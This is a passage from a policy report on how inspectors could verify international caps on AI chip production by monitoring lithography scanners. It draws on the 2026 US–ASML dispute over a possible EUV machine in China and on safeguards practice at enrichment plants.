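A dishonest fab could use the innocent explanations to hide production. For example, it could hide 1,000 wafers by declaring 21 exposures per wafer when the true number was 20. Inspectors would need their own evidence of the number of layers, perhaps from the recipes or from taking apart a finished chip. Rework is easier to check if they can follow individual wafers, because a reworked wafer is exposed twice for the same layer. They could account for unfinished wafers by counting them at the start and end of the month, much as inspectors at an enrichment plant account for the uranium still inside it.

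The check also assumes that the count is genuine, that it covers every EUV scanner in the fab, and that the inspectors can tell test wafers from products. It would miss hidden wafers made entirely with DUV scanners, so those machines would need their own count.

In the last row of the table, the total is exactly right even though the fab has made 1,000 wafers of an undeclared chip. To find these wafers, inspectors would have to use the mask and recipe records and check whether the pattern on each mask matched its label.

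## Would vendor or fab data satisfy an inspector?

In the spring of 2026, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told ASML's senior executives that Washington was worried an EUV machine might have reached China in violation of export controls. ASML replied with figures from its own records and a description of its service network. The dispute involved no treaty or inspectorate, but it gives some idea of how far a vendor's data can settle a question for people who don't trust the vendor.

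### The missing machine that may not exist

Bloomberg first reported the story on 19 June, citing people familiar with the meetings. Most later accounts repeat Bloomberg's without independently confirming it. ASML's denial is better sourced, because the company also gave it directly to other news organisations.

TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (2026) reports that ASML wrote a document titled "No Indication of Any ASML EUV System in China" after a meeting with Lutnick in April and circulated it among officials in Washington. In the document, which Bloomberg's reporters saw, ASML counted 314 EUV machines operating worldwide and 26 that it had decommissioned, none of them in China. ASML also said that it could automatically detect "any interruption, abnormal behavior, or loss of connectivity" across the fleet, and that customers could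 not move a machine without its help.

Senior US officials told Bloomberg anonymously that ASML was not acting in good faith and that they had evidence it had exported EUV-related equipment to China, including special equipment for transporting the machines. They would not show the evidence, calling it too sensitive, and did not claim to have proof of an EUV machine running in China. Gore-Langton (2026) also reports in *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* that the Commerce Department did not answer when Bloomberg asked whether it had such proof. US officials had voiced similar suspicions before, also without producing evidence.

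The same day, *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*, by Shah, Dey and Peverieri, reported that ASML had told Reuters it had never shipped an EUV machine to China, or any part or equipment "specially designed to be used in an EUV machine". ASML has sold many DUV machines to China, and equipment that serves both types would not be specially designed for EUV. So the officials could have seen evidence of a real shipment even if ASML's statement was true. The shipping records and the equipment's specifications might resolve this, but neither side appears to have published them.

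The Chinese chipmaker SMIC bought one EUV machine, but it never left the Netherlands, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped*. The Dutch government has blocked such sales since 2019, after Washington pressed it to do so.

By early December 2026, neither side appeared to have made any further evidence public. ASML's document is probably based on detailed records, but the published accounts describe only totals and assurances, so it sits close to a bare declaration on the scale of control. ASML was also the company under suspicion, so an inspector would have treated the document as something to check, much like an enrichment plant's list of cylinders.

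### How much is "no indication" worth?

ASML claimed that its network had shown no sign of a missing machine. How reassuring that is depends on how likely the network would be to detect one.

Suppose an official starts out thinking that there is a 2% chance that a machine has gone to China. If the network would notice 95% of such diversions, its silence cuts the chance to about 0.1%:

(0.02 × 0.05) ÷ (0.02 × 0.05 + 0.98) ≈ 0.001

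If the network would detect just half of them, the chance falls only to about 1%. ASML has not published a detection rate. There also seems to be no public record of a test in which someone disconnected a machine without warning, or sent the network false data, to see how the company reacted.

Detecting an interruption is also easier than explaining it. If each of the 314 machines lost its connection twice a year for ordinary reasons, ASML would have 628 interruptions to investigate, or about twelve a week. An inspector would want to know how long each one lasted and how ASML established the cause. Short breaks wouldn't matter much for finding a missing machine, since nobody can remove 180 tonnes of equipment in an afternoon, but a break of several weeks would matter a great deal.

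A customer might try to hide a long break by leaving a computer at the old site to send plausible data. That would be difficult to keep up, because ASML's engineers use the data to diagnose faults and also visit the machines. An engineer who came to replace a part would find the machine gone. These visits are probably better evidence of where a machine is than the data sent over the network.

### The case for ASML's records

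ASML's records would be useful to an inspectorate starting from nothing. They already exist, cover the company's EUV machines in every country, and start at the factory where each machine was built. The IAEA has no comparable records for Iran's centrifuges, which are small, number in the thousands and can come from workshops that inspectors have never seen. ASML's document covered 340 machines, few enough for a small team to visit them all.

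The machines are also very hard to steal. Each one is about the size of a school bus and has around 100,000 components. Tom's Hardware reports that ASML ships them only by air, on several planes, and argues that intercepting a shipment would cause an international scandal. A thief would then have to reassemble the machine and keep it running without ASML's engineers, and EUV machines need constant servicing. ASML argues that this could hardly happen without its knowledge, which is persuasive for a complete, working machine.

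An inspector could still ask whether the list itself is complete. The check resembles a material balance:

machines built = machines operating + machines decommissioned + machines not yet operating

The published accounts list 314 operating machines and 26 decommissioned ones, but they don't say how many finished machines were still in ASML's factory, in transit or being installed. The machine that SMIC bought might belong in that group. If ASML left a machine out of both the number built and the count by status, the totals would still match, so the inspector would need a source other than ASML for the number built. ASML's suppliers could perhaps provide it, since they know how many sets of major parts they delivered.

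Even one missing EUV scanner would matter under a cap on chip production. A busy scanner makes half a million exposures a year, enough for 25,000 wafers at 20 exposures per wafer. If each wafer yielded 30 working AI processors, an assumed but reasonable figure, that would make 750,000 processors a year. A stolen scanner without ASML's support would surely produce far fewer, but inspectors would still have to account for it.

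### Where it is, how much it ran, what it printed

The dispute was only about where the machines were. To enforce a cap, inspectors would also need to know how much each machine ran and what it printed, and a vendor's data is weaker on both.

ASML's count of exposures depends on data from a computer inside the customer's fab, relayed by a server on the same site. ASML could check the count against the customer's spare-part orders. Suppose one part of the light source lasts for 30,000 exposures on average. A machine that reported 250,000 exposures a year should need about eight of these parts annually. If it really made 500,000, it would need about seventeen, and ASML would probably notice.

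Small amounts of hidden production would be much harder to detect. The fab in the earlier example declared 408,000 exposures a month, or about 4.9 million a year, which would use up about 163 of these parts. Secretly making another 1,000 wafers every month would use about eight more a year. If the parts fail at random, the number needed would typically vary by about 13 from year to year, so the extra eight would not stand out. Parts orders could reveal that a scanner was running at twice its declared rate, but inspectors would need a count they could trust to detect a 5% surplus.

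ASML may have little data on what a machine printed beyond mask and recipe names, which the fab chooses and may not share. The fab's own production system has much better information, because it links each wafer to a product, an order and hundreds of steps on other companies' machines. To pass off an AI processor as a phone chip, a fab would need consistent false records for lithography, etching, testing and packaging. But the fab keeps all those records itself, so a careful one could make them agree.

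A vendor like ASML could therefore give inspectors good evidence of where its EUV machines are and useful supporting evidence of how heavily they are used. Evidence of what the machines print would come mainly from the company being inspected.

### Vendor data and fab data against the same standards

The table applies the standards that inspectors use for enrichment instruments to the two kinds of data as they exist today.

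| Standard | Vendor data | Fab data |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Separate company, but the fab is its customer | None, if the fab is under suspicion |
| Custody | Passes through the fab and the vendor first | Stays with the fab until it hands over a copy |
| Resistance to tampering | Encrypted in transit, exposed at both ends | Open to changes by fab staff |
| Completeness | One maker's connected machines, in any country | All makers' machines, but only in declared fabs |
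| Access for all parties | Up to the fab, the vendor and the vendor's government | Up to the fab and its government |

Vendor data does best on independence. To hide 1,000 wafers, a fab would have to remove 20,400 exposures from both its own production records and the counts that reach ASML. The fab could change its own database fairly easily, but to change the scanner's count it would have to interfere with ASML's software or the outgoing data without leaving traces that ASML's engineers might spot. If inspectors received the two sets of records separately, they would catch a fab that had changed only one.

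A more capable fab could change both sets of records without ASML's help, because it physically controls the scanner and the server that relays the data. Agreement between the two sets is better evidence than agreement between records at Georges Besse II, where Orano owned every data stream, but it still isn't fully independent confirmation.

The vendor also has its own interests. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. A company that reported a large customer to an inspectorate could lose that customer, and perhaps others who feared the same treatment. A vendor might also hesitate to report its own mistakes. In the 2026 dispute, admitting that it had lost track of a machine would have damaged ASML's reputation and invited tighter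 export controls.

Vendor and fab data are both weak on custody. At Georges Besse II, the inspectorates receive each weight within minutes. A scanner's data would reach an inspector only when ASML or the fab chose to hand over a copy, possibly months after the exposure. Until then, the holder could correct an honest mistake or remove an awkward entry, and the inspector couldn't tell from the file which had happened.

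Encryption on the service link doesn't stop the fab or ASML from altering the data at either end. Public sources don't appear to describe scanners that sign each reading inside a sealed enclosure, so an inspector could not show that a count was the one the machine originally recorded. Fab data has the same weakness and is easier to falsify, because the people who enter the records and the people who could falsify them work for the same company.

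The data could still serve as supplementary information, as some operator data does at enrichment plants. But an inspectorate would have no scanner measurements of its own to compare it with.

### Machines that send no data

A decommissioned machine sends no live data. Once ASML has recorded it as retired, no data is expected, so the network can't show whether the machine is in storage or has been moved or sold for parts. For the 26 retired EUV machines, an inspector would have to rely on paperwork or go and look. Published accounts of ASML's document don't give the machines' locations or condition. Some may be beyond repair, while others may still contain mirrors, stages or light sources that another programme would want.

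ASML's network also can't cover machines that ASML didn't build. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team of former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine in China. Tom's Hardware considers it impossible to build an EUV scanner from spare parts or by reverse engineering. Both could be right if the prototype's builders relied on what they knew and made their own parts, or if the prototype is still far from a scanner that can mass-produce chips.

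The prototype complicates the dispute because any signs of EUV work that American intelligence picked up in China could have come from a Chinese machine. ASML's records couldn't establish whether such a machine existed, since they would show all of ASML's machines in their proper places either way. The records could help show that no ASML EUV machine is in China, but not that there are no EUV machines there at all.

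For a cap on AI chips, DUV scanners leave a bigger gap. If ASML's count is right, none of its EUV machines is in China, yet Chinese fabs make advanced chips. *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer on lithography, explains that they use Western DUV machines they were still able to buy. The post gives an estimate of 350 advanced scanners operating in China. Even complete and honest data on all 314 EUV machines would not show an inspector how many chips the scanners in China had printed. ASML also has DUV data, though probably with more gaps.

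Fab data would fill some of these gaps because it covers every maker's machines, but a secret fab would send no records to anyone. ASML might notice if a scanner it had made was moved to such a fab or stopped sending data, but neither vendor nor fab data would show anything if the fab used a Chinese scanner.

### Who might deceive whom?

At an enrichment plant, the IAEA assumes that the operator might cheat with the state's help. More parties handle scanner data, and a company or government with no connection to the fab could falsify it.

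| Possible deceiver | Likely aim | Likely method | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fab operator | Make more chips than declared | Edit production records, invent rework or disconnect a scanner | The scanner's maker |
| Host state | Hide a national programme | Order the fab and any local scanner maker to supply matching false records | A foreign scanner maker |
| Vendor | Hide an illegal sale or protect a customer | Leave out a machine or lower its count | The fab, customs officers or parts suppliers |
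| Vendor's government | Protect allied fabs or discredit a rival | Press the vendor to withhold or change data | The accused fab and its government |

Vendor data is best protected against deception when the vendor and the fab have different interests. A Chinese fab with an ASML scanner would have to deceive a Dutch company that knows the machine better than the fab does. If the fab replaced that scanner with a Chinese one, the fab and the vendor could both answer to the host government. Vendor data would then be no more independent than fab data, however good the software was.

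Individuals can also act against their own company. Gore-Langton recalls a 2018 US court ruling that a competitor set up by former ASML staff had stolen ASML's secrets. An employee in another job might be able to change a service record. So even an inspector who trusted ASML's management would want to know who could edit its data and whether the system logged edits.

The United States fits none of the rows in the table. It made an accusation but would not show its evidence, and an accuser can be mistaken or dishonest too. Bloomberg wrote that ASML was left to prove a negative. Data that both sides had accepted in advance would have protected ASML, much as authenticated instruments protect an honest plant operator from a false alarm. Without such data, Washington and ASML could doubt each other's evidence, and outsiders could not check either side's.

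### Who would get to see the data?

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI chip production, each would want to check the other. By ASML's count, all of its operating EUV machines are outside China, so China would learn the most from the EUV data. It would want to know how much the machines in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States were printing. The United States would be more interested in DUV data from China.

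Vendor data can favor one side even when it is independent of the fab. ASML has so far given its assurances to Washington, and has reportedly offered to inform Washington about its Chinese customers. Even if nothing came of the offer, a Chinese fab that heard of it would have reason to send ASML as little data as possible, and Beijing would have reason to doubt anything ASML reported about fabs in US-allied countries. Beijing also knows that the Dutch government tightened controls on DUV exports in 2023 after an agreement with Washington and Tokyo.

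The Netherlands doesn't simply follow the United States, though. Since the summer, the argument in Washington has shifted towards DUV machines and the MATCH Act, a bill that would force allies to tighten their export controls on China or face American restrictions on their equipment. The version attached to the Senate's defence bill would ban sales of immersion scanners, the most advanced DUV type, and stop ASML from servicing those already in China, according to @lithos_graphein. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. On 26 November, the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the government opposed the bill's reach beyond American borders and was working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop it (Ma (2026), *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*, a Chinese state-run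 account citing Bloomberg and Reuters).

A ban on servicing scanners in China would weaken vendor data where inspectors have the fewest alternatives. ASML's engineers would stop visiting the machines, and inspectors could no longer use its parts orders to estimate roughly how much the machines ran. ASML might also lose its remote link to them, depending on how the law defined servicing. The scanners might keep running, because Chinese fabs would look for parts and technicians elsewhere. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued in October that the law would also speed up China's development of competing machines. ASML's records would then cover fewer of China's scanners each year.

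Fab data would not depend on ASML's right to do business in China, but each fab would have to open its records, including its customers' secrets, to a rival's inspectors. A government could limit disclosure to a few totals, but those would omit the product and mask names that inspectors need to tell what a fab printed.

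## Which safeguards lessons carry over to scanners?

Several groups have proposed international limits on AI that would involve monitoring chip fabs, but none appears to have published a plan for what inspectors would measure at a scanner. Inspectors have decades of experience with similar problems at enrichment plants. No inspectorate has tried the methods they use there on a scanner, so any judgement about how well those methods would carry over is an inference.

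### What the proposals leave open

The most detailed treaty text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt the development of AI far smarter than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a technical body overseen by the United States and China track every new AI chip from the fab to a declared data centre. Fabs where tracking isn't feasible would have to stop making AI chips, and the two governments could jointly cap annual production. The draft leaves the monitoring methods to a future annex.

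The treaty text would restrict sales and transfers of chipmaking equipment, including lithography machines. The commentary suggests starting monitoring with memory, logic chips, packaging and "key inputs" such as EUV machines. An annex that covered only EUV machines would miss the AI chips that Chinese fabs already make with DUV machines.

Scher and colleagues cite the precedent of a 1987 treaty that banned a class of American and Soviet missiles. For thirteen years inspectors could watch the gates of former missile factories, where they weighed and sometimes X-rayed any vehicle big enough to carry a banned missile. That method suits scanners better than chips. An EUV machine travels in roughly 250 crates, according to Silicon Canals, so inspectors at a gate could hardly overlook one. But one person could walk out with a carrier of 25 wafers, which holds 750 AI processors at 30 per wafer.

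Researchers also disagree about how ready fab monitoring is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) rated the inspection and continuous monitoring of fabs as highly feasible in under a year, but left the details of tracking chip production to future work. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gave fab inspections only a "medium" readiness rating, meaning they still need significant work. It rated shutting fabs down higher because satellites and electricity monitoring could confirm a shutdown. A cap is harder to verify because inspectors at a working fab would have to find 20,400 forbidden exposures among 408,000 permitted ones, whereas any production at a closed fab is a violation.

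*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Six include some form of production tracking, three include fab inspections and two include production caps. None includes both inspections and caps. This may partly be due to labelling, since the draft treaty does provide for monitoring at fabs. The paper considers only technical feasibility, not legal or commercial obstacles.

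*Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, comes closest to a scanner-specific proposal. It recommended that Washington require location tracking in suitable chipmaking machines, and that the makers routinely inspect their customers' fabs to check that the machines were used only for permitted kinds of chip. These would be American export rules, so China would get no right to check American or Taiwanese fabs in return. Location tracking also can't show how many wafers a machine has exposed.

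### Build the safeguards in early

Tolk and Zendel warn that adding authentication to a finished design has proved expensive and may be impossible. This lesson holds for new scanners. An EUV machine takes months to install, which should leave time to fit and test a sealed recorder. One recorder design could probably serve every machine of the same model.

It is too late to apply this lesson to the scanners already in use, so inspectors would have to fit their equipment around them. Huxiu's *美方欲切断在华DUV维保，荷兰：美国不是ASML的老板* (2026), a Chinese trade-press article, reports that ASML counts 314 working EUV scanners and that China has about 343 of ASML's immersion DUV scanners.

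ASML also has little commercial reason to build in a recorder that its customers don't want, but governments could make one a condition of export licences. A recent Dutch opinion piece went further, proposing that the most advanced scanners be sold only to organisations that respect the rule of law and develop AI safely. Van Gerven (2026) replies in *You can’t address AI’s risks by banning ASML’s exports* that only international agreements can put meaningful limits on AI. A recorder ordered by one side alone would face a similar problem, because the other side would have little reason to trust it.

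### Sign the data near the sensor

The lesson about protecting sensors also applies to scanners, but a scanner has far too many for inspectors to protect them all. Two useful signals would be the completion of each exposure and the number of pulses from the light source. Both probably pass through controllers that only the scanner's maker fully understands, so inspectors would need the maker's help to access these signals.

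The cable between the scanner and the fab's computer is easier to reach. A box there could sign each message as it passed, as the EDAS boxes did at Springfields. The fab could then no longer edit the record unnoticed, but it could still alter the scanner's software before the messages reached the box.

Better security on that cable could hinder inspectors. If fabs adopt the encrypted link that SEMI's task force has proposed, a box on the cable won't be able to read the messages without the keys. The scanner would have to share the keys or sign the messages itself. This would be easier to settle while the standard is still in draft.

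Inspectors would also need the maker's help to interpret the logs. Scher and colleagues describe a precedent in START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. The two sides exchanged almost all the data that their missiles transmitted during test flights, and had to supply any playback equipment and format details needed to read it. A scanner agreement could similarly require makers to explain their event codes.

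### Send the data one way

One-way data transfer carries over almost unchanged. A data diode would protect a fab from the inspectors' computers, as one does at the Georges Besse II enrichment plant, and it would keep working if the fab unplugged the vendor's service link in a crisis.

A diode makes data flow in one direction but doesn't limit what is sent, so the host might fear that an inspector's device was sending out more than the two sides had agreed. *If you can't trust then verify*, a forum post, says that decades of arms-control talks between the United States and Russia never produced a chip design that both sides trusted, because each feared that the other's spies would hide something in it. For a simple count of exposures, the device could sign its messages without encrypting them. The fab could then read everything that left the building but couldn't change it without invalidating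 the signature.

### Record continuously, report rarely

At enrichment plants, inspectors can protect secrets by taking readings only every few hours, because a cylinder stays in its station for days. This doesn't work for scanners, because one that processes 220 wafers an hour could expose 440 wafers between two readings taken two hours apart and look idle at both.

A sealed counter would solve this by recording every exposure but releasing only a running total, perhaps once a month. Inspectors would get a complete count, and the fab could keep its daily production pattern and stoppages private. A fab might ask to report a single total for all its scanners, but then inspectors couldn't check whether a scanner it had reported as broken was really idle.

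A fab's most valuable secrets are in its masks, recipes and yields. Reporting this information less often would not protect it, so the useful limit for scanners is on what the data contains.

### Get the declaration first

The IAEA holds back its measurements until the operator has made a declaration, so that the operator can't exploit random errors in them. Keeping a scanner's count secret from the fab would achieve little, because a working counter has no random error to exploit and the fab runs the machine, so it already knows roughly what the count will be.

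The deadline for the declaration matters more. A fab that reports its rework at the end of the month can choose whatever figure makes the totals agree. To hide 1,000 wafers in the earlier example, it would claim 28,400 reworked exposures instead of 8,000. If it had to report rework within a day, through an electronic mailbox like those at some enrichment plants, it would need to invent about 680 cases every day and assign each to a particular wafer. An inspector who arrived that day could ask to see some of those wafers.

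Secrecy still matters for the inspectors' own sensors. Tolk and Zendel advise disguising the signal when one device triggers another, such as a motion sensor that starts a camera. Otherwise someone could learn how much movement sets off the camera and stay below that level.

### Keep an independent physical measurement

Measuring the material directly is probably the most important lesson for scanners, and the hardest to apply. Uranium-235 gives off the same gamma rays whatever the operator declares, but a wafer gives off nothing that marks it as an AI chip. Scher and colleagues point out that finished AI chips are easy to recognise by their large high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits. However, the memory is a separate component that is added to the processor during packaging, after the wafer has left the scanner.

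Inspectors could take a few wafers or chips at random and compare them with the declared design. Scher and Thiergart suggest this kind of sampling to check that new chips contain agreed security features. Sampling chips this way would be the closest equivalent to sampling gas from a header pipe.

Inspectors could count exposures independently by watching the carriers that bring wafers to each scanner. With 25 wafers in each carrier, the declared 408,000 exposures would take 16,320 visits a month. The 1,000 hidden wafers would add 816 visits, which a camera above the loading ports could count. But if the fab declared 24 wafers in every carrier and loaded 25, it could hide about 4% of its exposures without any extra visits. Inspectors would therefore need to weigh the carriers or see inside them.

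Electricity use is a cruder measure. Scher and Thiergart suggest comparing data centres' expected and actual power use, but warn that this is difficult where old and new chips are mixed. A meter on a scanner could probably show whether it was busy or idle. There appears to be no public evidence that a meter could reveal a 5% surplus, especially when the dose varies from layer to layer.

### Visit without warning

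Unannounced visits would be as valuable in a fab as in an enrichment plant, but a new agreement would have to grant the right to make them. Current experience in China is discouraging. According to members of Congress quoted in a 2026 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, American visits to check how Chinese companies use exported equipment need advance permission from the Chinese authorities and can take weeks or months to arrange. Chinese security personnel escort the visitors.

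Inspectors who had to give several weeks' notice could still confirm that a scanner was in place and its seals were intact. They would be unlikely to catch undeclared wafers, which could have left the building long before the inspectors arrived. The draft treaty suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any large group of AI chips within 12 hours of an international airport, but it sets no such standard for fabs.

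For data centres, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors could visit only to check randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with the remote monitoring. At a fab, they could examine the seals on a few scanners and compare the counters with the data they had already received. This would be less intrusive than a full inspection, though it wouldn't reveal a scanner that the fab had never declared.

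### Agree what silence means

Natanz showed how much information inspectors can lose when instruments stop reporting and there is no automatic response. At a fab, the deadline for restoring them would probably have to be shorter than the three to four weeks that the IAEA had in Iran. If each wafer needs 20 exposures, a scanner that makes 1,400 exposures a day can process 70 wafers, enough for about 2,100 AI processors. Ten such scanners could process enough wafers for 147,000 processors in a week.

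A sealed counter with a battery would keep counting while the connection was down, so most interruptions would be harmless. Inspectors would need to act quickly only if the counter stopped or someone broke its seal.

The draft treaty already requires fabs without working monitoring to stop making AI chips. But the United States and China could each veto the technical body's decisions. If a fab's owner insisted that the monitoring was good enough, its government could presumably block a ruling against it. The treaty itself would therefore need to say that a scanner must stop if its counter sends no data for an agreed number of days.

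### Three possible arrangements

Inspectors could monitor scanners with their own sensors, with copies of existing data, or through the vendor. The entries in this table are inferences, because nobody appears to have tried any of these arrangements for an inspectorate.

| | Inspector-owned sensors around the scanner | Scanner or fab data copied into inspectors' custody | Vendor telemetry with audits |
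|---|---|---|---|
| What it uses | Power meters, carrier counts and cameras | Signed exposure counts, with mask and recipe records | The maker's service data, parts orders and engineers' visits |
| Could detect | Use of a scanner reported as idle, extra carriers, removal of a machine | Later changes to records, exposures that don't match declared wafers | Missing or disconnected machines, use far above the declared level |
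| Would miss | What the scanner printed, extra wafers inside a carrier | False data entered before copying, undeclared scanners | Small surpluses, false labels, other makers' machines |
| Who must cooperate | The fab and its government | The fab, its government and probably the scanner's maker | The maker, its government and the fab |
| Untested | Whether the sensors could reveal a 5% surplus | Whether a signed copy can come from inside a scanner without disrupting it | How reliably the maker would notice false or missing data |

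The position of the sensors matters. SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-A-Mole* describes two SMIC fabs joined by a bridge, where an automated overhead track can carry wafers between them. If inspectors watched the doors of only one building, wafers could leave through the other. Sensors at every scanner would avoid this problem but cost more, and they would still have to cover both buildings.

Researchers who work on verifying AI agreements recommend overlapping methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) defines a "layer" as a set of methods that could do the whole job alone, so that several layers provide redundancy. None of the arrangements in the table would count as a layer for a production cap, because each leaves out something essential. Copied data comes closest, and combined with the inspectors' own carrier counts and random wafer samples, it could cover both how much a declared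 fab produced and what it printed.

Vendor telemetry would be most useful for locating machines. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that private companies already do verification work in other industries, such as airlines checking passenger lists, but adds that self-reporting can't replace outside oversight. Auditors could test a vendor by arranging with fabs to disconnect scanners without the vendor's knowledge. If the vendor noticed all 30 disconnections in a test, the auditors could be about 95% confident that it would catch at least 90% of similar ones. Showing a rate of at least 95% with the same confidence would take 59 disconnections without a miss. A fab that sent convincing false data would be harder to detect, so the auditors would have to test for that separately.

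### Trade secrets, downtime and updates

Fabs would object that inspectors might learn their secrets and those of their customers. A count of exposures reveals little more than how busy the machines are. Mask and recipe records are more sensitive, but inspectors wouldn't need to see them all. For each lot, the fab could combine the record with a long random number and give inspectors only the hash of the two, which reveals nothing about the mask. If inspectors later chose to check that lot, the fab would have to produce the record and the random number, and inspectors could detect any change by recomputing the hash and comparing it with the original.

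Inspectors would also have to compare a wafer from the lot with the record, in case the record had been false from the start. Suppose a fab declares 20,000 wafers in 800 lots, and 40 of the lots secretly contain a different chip. Inspectors who checked 20 random lots would have about a 65% chance of picking at least one of the 40, and checking 45 lots would raise that to about 90%. The comparison could be done inside the fab, with only a "match" or "no match" leaving the building. Both sides would then have to trust the device that made the comparison, and nobody appears to have solved that problem.

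Downtime is a serious objection to putting equipment inside the scanner but a weak one to cameras and carrier counters. At an assumed 2,000 euros a minute, an eight-hour stop would cost nearly a million euros. Fitting the equipment during planned maintenance could avoid much of that cost. Silicon Canals reports that an EUV machine's collector mirror needs replacing about once a year, with ASML's engineers present. Technicians using those stops could equip all 314 machines in roughly a year, at about six a week. The smooth trial of the EDAS boxes at Springfields is only mildly reassuring, because a scanner is far more delicate than a scale for cylinders.

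Software updates are harder to reconcile with safeguards. The IAEA approves and installs every software change on shared equipment, but a fab couldn't reasonably wait for an inspectorate to do the same for a scanner. The inspectorate could instead keep its own recorder separate and require approval only for changes to the recorder. The vendor could update everything else once it had given inspectors a hash of the new software.

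An update could still change what the scanner sent to the recorder. Inspectors could look for this by comparing exposure counts with carrier counts before and after each update. If the two counts agreed within 1% before an update and differed by 5% afterwards, inspectors would have good reason to ask for an explanation. This check would be weaker than approving each update in advance, but it wouldn't delay urgent repairs.

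### Service bans and home-made scanners

A ban on servicing scanners in China would undermine any arrangement that relied on the vendor. According to Huxiu, the MATCH Act's definition of servicing covers on-site repairs, remote support, calibration, fault diagnosis and software updates. Huxiu expected Congress to vote around mid-December 2026 on attaching the bill to the annual defence act.

An exception for verification would be possible in principle. The March text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) called for allies to require licences for servicing at certain fabs and to deny those licences. A June amendment (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) called for a presumption of denial for exports to key fabs but mentioned only a licence requirement for servicing. Even *Selling the Forges of the Future* accepted that Washington might license some servicing if needed to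 protect the integrity of the machines, and gave lithography as an example. A licence could let engineers check seals and read counters. However, a Chinese fab would have much less reason to welcome engineers who could inspect its scanners but not repair them.

Vendor access may shrink even without a ban. The select committee's 2026 report cites a *Financial Times* story that Chinese fabs were upgrading older ASML machines with second-hand parts and outside engineers. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, argues that a ban would push China to build its own maintenance business and that the lost influence would never return. An inspectorate wanting to monitor DUV scanners in China for many years would do better to make its agreement with the fabs and their government, and use ASML's data only as a supplement.

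The same applies to Chinese-made scanners, since a Chinese maker might have to follow its government's orders. In October 2025, the House committee wrote that China had not yet produced a commercially viable DUV or EUV machine. *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), from the American security think tank CNAS, reports that China's EUV prototype is not expected to be commercially viable before 2030. There may therefore still be time to agree on rules before such machines are common.

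Cameras, power meters and carrier counts would work with any make of scanner. Copied data could also work across makes if Chinese manufacturers followed the SEMI standards, though inspectors would need to test the machines' counters themselves. Undeclared scanners are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a secret fab can't make leading AI chips today because it would be too large and complex to hide, but they expect this to change if dangerous AI comes to need fewer chips. They add that tracking chipmaking equipment would help.

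Tracking would have to start where the scanners are built. Inspectors could give each machine a sealed identity tag as it left the factory and then follow it to a declared fab. To catch a factory that left machines off its list, they could compare the number of scanners it declared with deliveries of parts that every scanner needs, such as lenses and wafer stages. A state that also made those parts could falsify both figures, so inspectors would need access to the parts suppliers too.
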